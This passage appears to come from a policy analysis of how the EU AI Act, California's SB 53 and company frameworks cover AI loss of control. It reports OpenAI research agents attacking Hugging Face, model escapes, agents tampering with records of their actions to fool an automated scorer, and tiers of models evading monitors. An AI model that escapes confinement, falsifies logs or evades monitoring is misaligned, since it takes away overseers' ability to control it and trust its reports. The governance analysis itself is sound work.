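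The Commission, the EU's executive, interprets its powers broadly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that providers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on this. He points out that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts a product on the market.

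Both could be right about a model that eventually goes on sale, because its provider might then have to show that it had managed the risks since training began. They conflict over a model that is never sold. OpenAI's case involves both kinds of model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in July, so OpenAI can't easily argue that it was testing Sol before release. But nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. On a strict reading, the Act would apply only to the smaller part of the attack, carried out by agents running on Sol.

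*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how the Act could cover models that only the developer's staff use. According to the preamble, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. An agent is such a system, and a company arguably puts it into service by giving it to its own employees. The preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose agents help to build its next commercial model would have trouble claiming this exemption.

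This argument would help the Commission more with an internal rogue deployment than with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than using them for its work. Pistillo accepts that it is unclear which tests and other pre-deployment activities are exempt.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, by comparison with the EU's law on chemicals. That law counts work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up a production process as product research. On this reading, the AI exemption would cover training a small model to study deception, but not improving the training of commercial models. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits, since the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science despite its enormous size.

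If "controlled conditions" became the test, the July experiment would be hard to classify. It reached another company's servers, so it was not under control in any ordinary sense. But under the guidance on the chemicals law, the question is whether the researchers had measures in place to limit exposure, and OpenAI could argue that it had such measures and they failed.

### Inquiries in Brussels

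The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual sales of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether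 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

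A missing report may be easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about the May incident involving RubyGems. The Commission therefore seems to think that at least some incidents in testing are reportable.

Its strongest power may not be much use against these routes. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with restrictions could say it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. An order to take a model off the market also has no effect on a model that was never released. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. OpenAI moved its frontier training offline without such an order, after its second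 model escape.

Victims might also sue. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that it lost control of the product against its will. Gori asks whether that defence should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

### Internal use and catastrophe in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) is much more explicit about internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from their own use of a model and from a model that circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal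 use, normally every three months.

The public can't see those summaries because the law exempts them from California's public records act. Only a few state officials learn anything from them about a company's internal systems.

The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. The developer's model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also do at least one of three things:

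- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose one fault in a shared model wipes the databases of 10,000 companies, costing each $150,000. The total damage is $1.5 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether this was one incident or 10,000. They could also argue that an agent which deleted data using permissions it had been given did not attack or evade anyone.

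Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The categories for stolen model weights and for loss of control apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report that a model had copied itself to a server abroad if the model had hurt nobody and had not deceived the developer.

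A developer must report deception, even when it injures no one, if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. In July, some agents tampered with the records of their actions during a test designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not protect OpenAI. But the tampering was apparently aimed at an automated scorer, and OpenAI could dispute that it made a catastrophe more likely.

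The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, far less than these companies could be fined in the EU. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state still has to prove its allegation that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A victory would show that a developer can be liable for an escape far less harmful than the catastrophes SB 53 describes.

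Apollo Research notes that the term "loss of control" also appears in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of what it means.

### What companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the EU's definition of loss of control with California's language about evading control and committing crimes. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May and said its older Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond the legal requirements in places, remained the basis of its approach.

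OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert; deceive people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it |
| 2 | Match an expert on long tasks; reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning |
| 3 | Surpass the best experts on most complex projects; work alone for long periods so stealthily that monitoring cannot rule out evasion |

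It calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improving AI. The tiers also describe a model's abilities, but in July the agents' choices were more surprising than their abilities.

OpenAI's framework covers models it has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. SB 53 is worded more broadly and mentions circumvention as one example of the risks from internal use. For example, a senior manager who used an approved model against his rivals would create a risk from internal use even if the model circumvented nothing. OpenAI has since gone beyond the framework by adding a safety review before internal use.

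Anthropic gives internal use more weight in its risk reports. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Microsoft has drafted rules for how its models behave. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's agents needed the second requirement when they faced exercises with no solution. However, Microsoft had not yet used the September draft in training, and written rules may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents also had instructions.

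### Replication loses its place in company policies

Autonomous replication used to be one of the main warning signs in these policies, and Air and colleagues trace how that changed. Anthropic's first policy listed replication as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked risks to a research category, so it can no longer hold up a release.

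OpenAI made this change in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It said it would track a risk only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and that replication did not yet qualify. Air and colleagues give no reason for Anthropic's decision. One defense of both changes is that copying harms nobody by itself, and that hacking, which copies may need in order to spread, has its own thresholds.

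Replication disappeared from the thresholds at an unfortunate time, though. Air and colleagues' experiments showed rapid progress between model generations, so replication was becoming easier to measure.

Self-replication still appears in risk assessments. A model copying itself out was one of the nine pathways in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, and the EU's Code names self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. OpenAI does not use the word in its own list of sources. Its closest example, in Tier 3, is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

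### Coverage by route

| Route | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of confinement | Yes, mainly as harmful manipulation | Mainly if an answer helps someone make a weapon | Yes, but the approach to manipulation is exploratory |
| Sandbox escape | Yes for released models; disputed for models in testing | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | Yes for released models; sometimes for internal ones |
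| Internal rogue deployment | Disputed | Yes, with regular summaries to the state | Yes, if the model circumvents oversight |
| External rogue deployment | Yes, including self-replication | Yes, but stolen weights alone need not be reported | Yes, through security for weights and Tier 3 |
| Misuse of granted access | Partly; people may still be able to shut the model down | Cyberattacks and serious crimes, but hardly biased reports | Partly; Tier 2 includes hidden flaws that survive expert review |
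| Gradual transfer of decisions | Only if the provider identifies it as a risk | No, because it is not a single incident | Not named |

SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. If a federal agency handed all its decisions to AI, the law would not require the developer to assess the resulting risks as long as the agency acted lawfully.

The EU's Code can cover a wider range of risks. The Dutch organisation ALLAI explains in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that providers must also look for risks beyond the four on the required list, including risks to fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Harm to democratic processes is one example. A provider could reasonably include a government's growing dependence on its model, but could also decide that this was for the government to deal with.

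Rules outside frontier safety come closer to covering this risk. The AI Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply, but they will require human oversight of an AI that decides who receives public benefits. The overseers will have to be able to override the AI and watch for automation bias. EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right to human review of important decisions made by a machine alone.

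These rules apply to one decision at a time. A benefits office could have an official sign off every claim and still be unable to operate for a week without AI. When institutions gradually hand decisions to AI, the law barely covers their ability to take those decisions back, though it covers the individual decisions better.

### Whether to regulate gradual transfer as an AI risk

Competition is the best reason to regulate gradual transfer, because a company can more easily afford to keep trained staff in reserve if its rivals have to do the same. Waiting for clear evidence could also take too long. Uuk and colleagues warn that risks with complicated causes can look less well supported than simpler ones even when the danger is comparable, and they advise regulators to adjust the evidence they expect. They were writing about power-seeking AI, but the point applies even more to gradual transfer,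 which has been studied in fewer experiments and may never produce an obvious incident.

On the other side, a developer is the wrong company to hold responsible, since OpenAI, for example, can't tell a government how many caseworkers to employ. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the problem, so a developer could satisfy a vague duty with paperwork. Voters may want a cheaper, faster tax office, and a safety regulator that stopped their elected government from automating it would take a decision away from the people whose control it was trying to protect. Uuk and colleagues also caution against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

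These objections are convincing against new duties for developers, but much weaker against duties for the institutions that use AI. EU banks must already have a plan for leaving a technology supplier that supports a critical service. A similar rule could require a tax office to show, in a yearly drill, how long it would take to switch to working without its AI. Regulators could apply this rule without deciding whether dependence counts as loss of control. Enforcement would be harder than with banks because the government would be regulating itself, and the minister paying for backup caseworkers might also be able to waive the rule.
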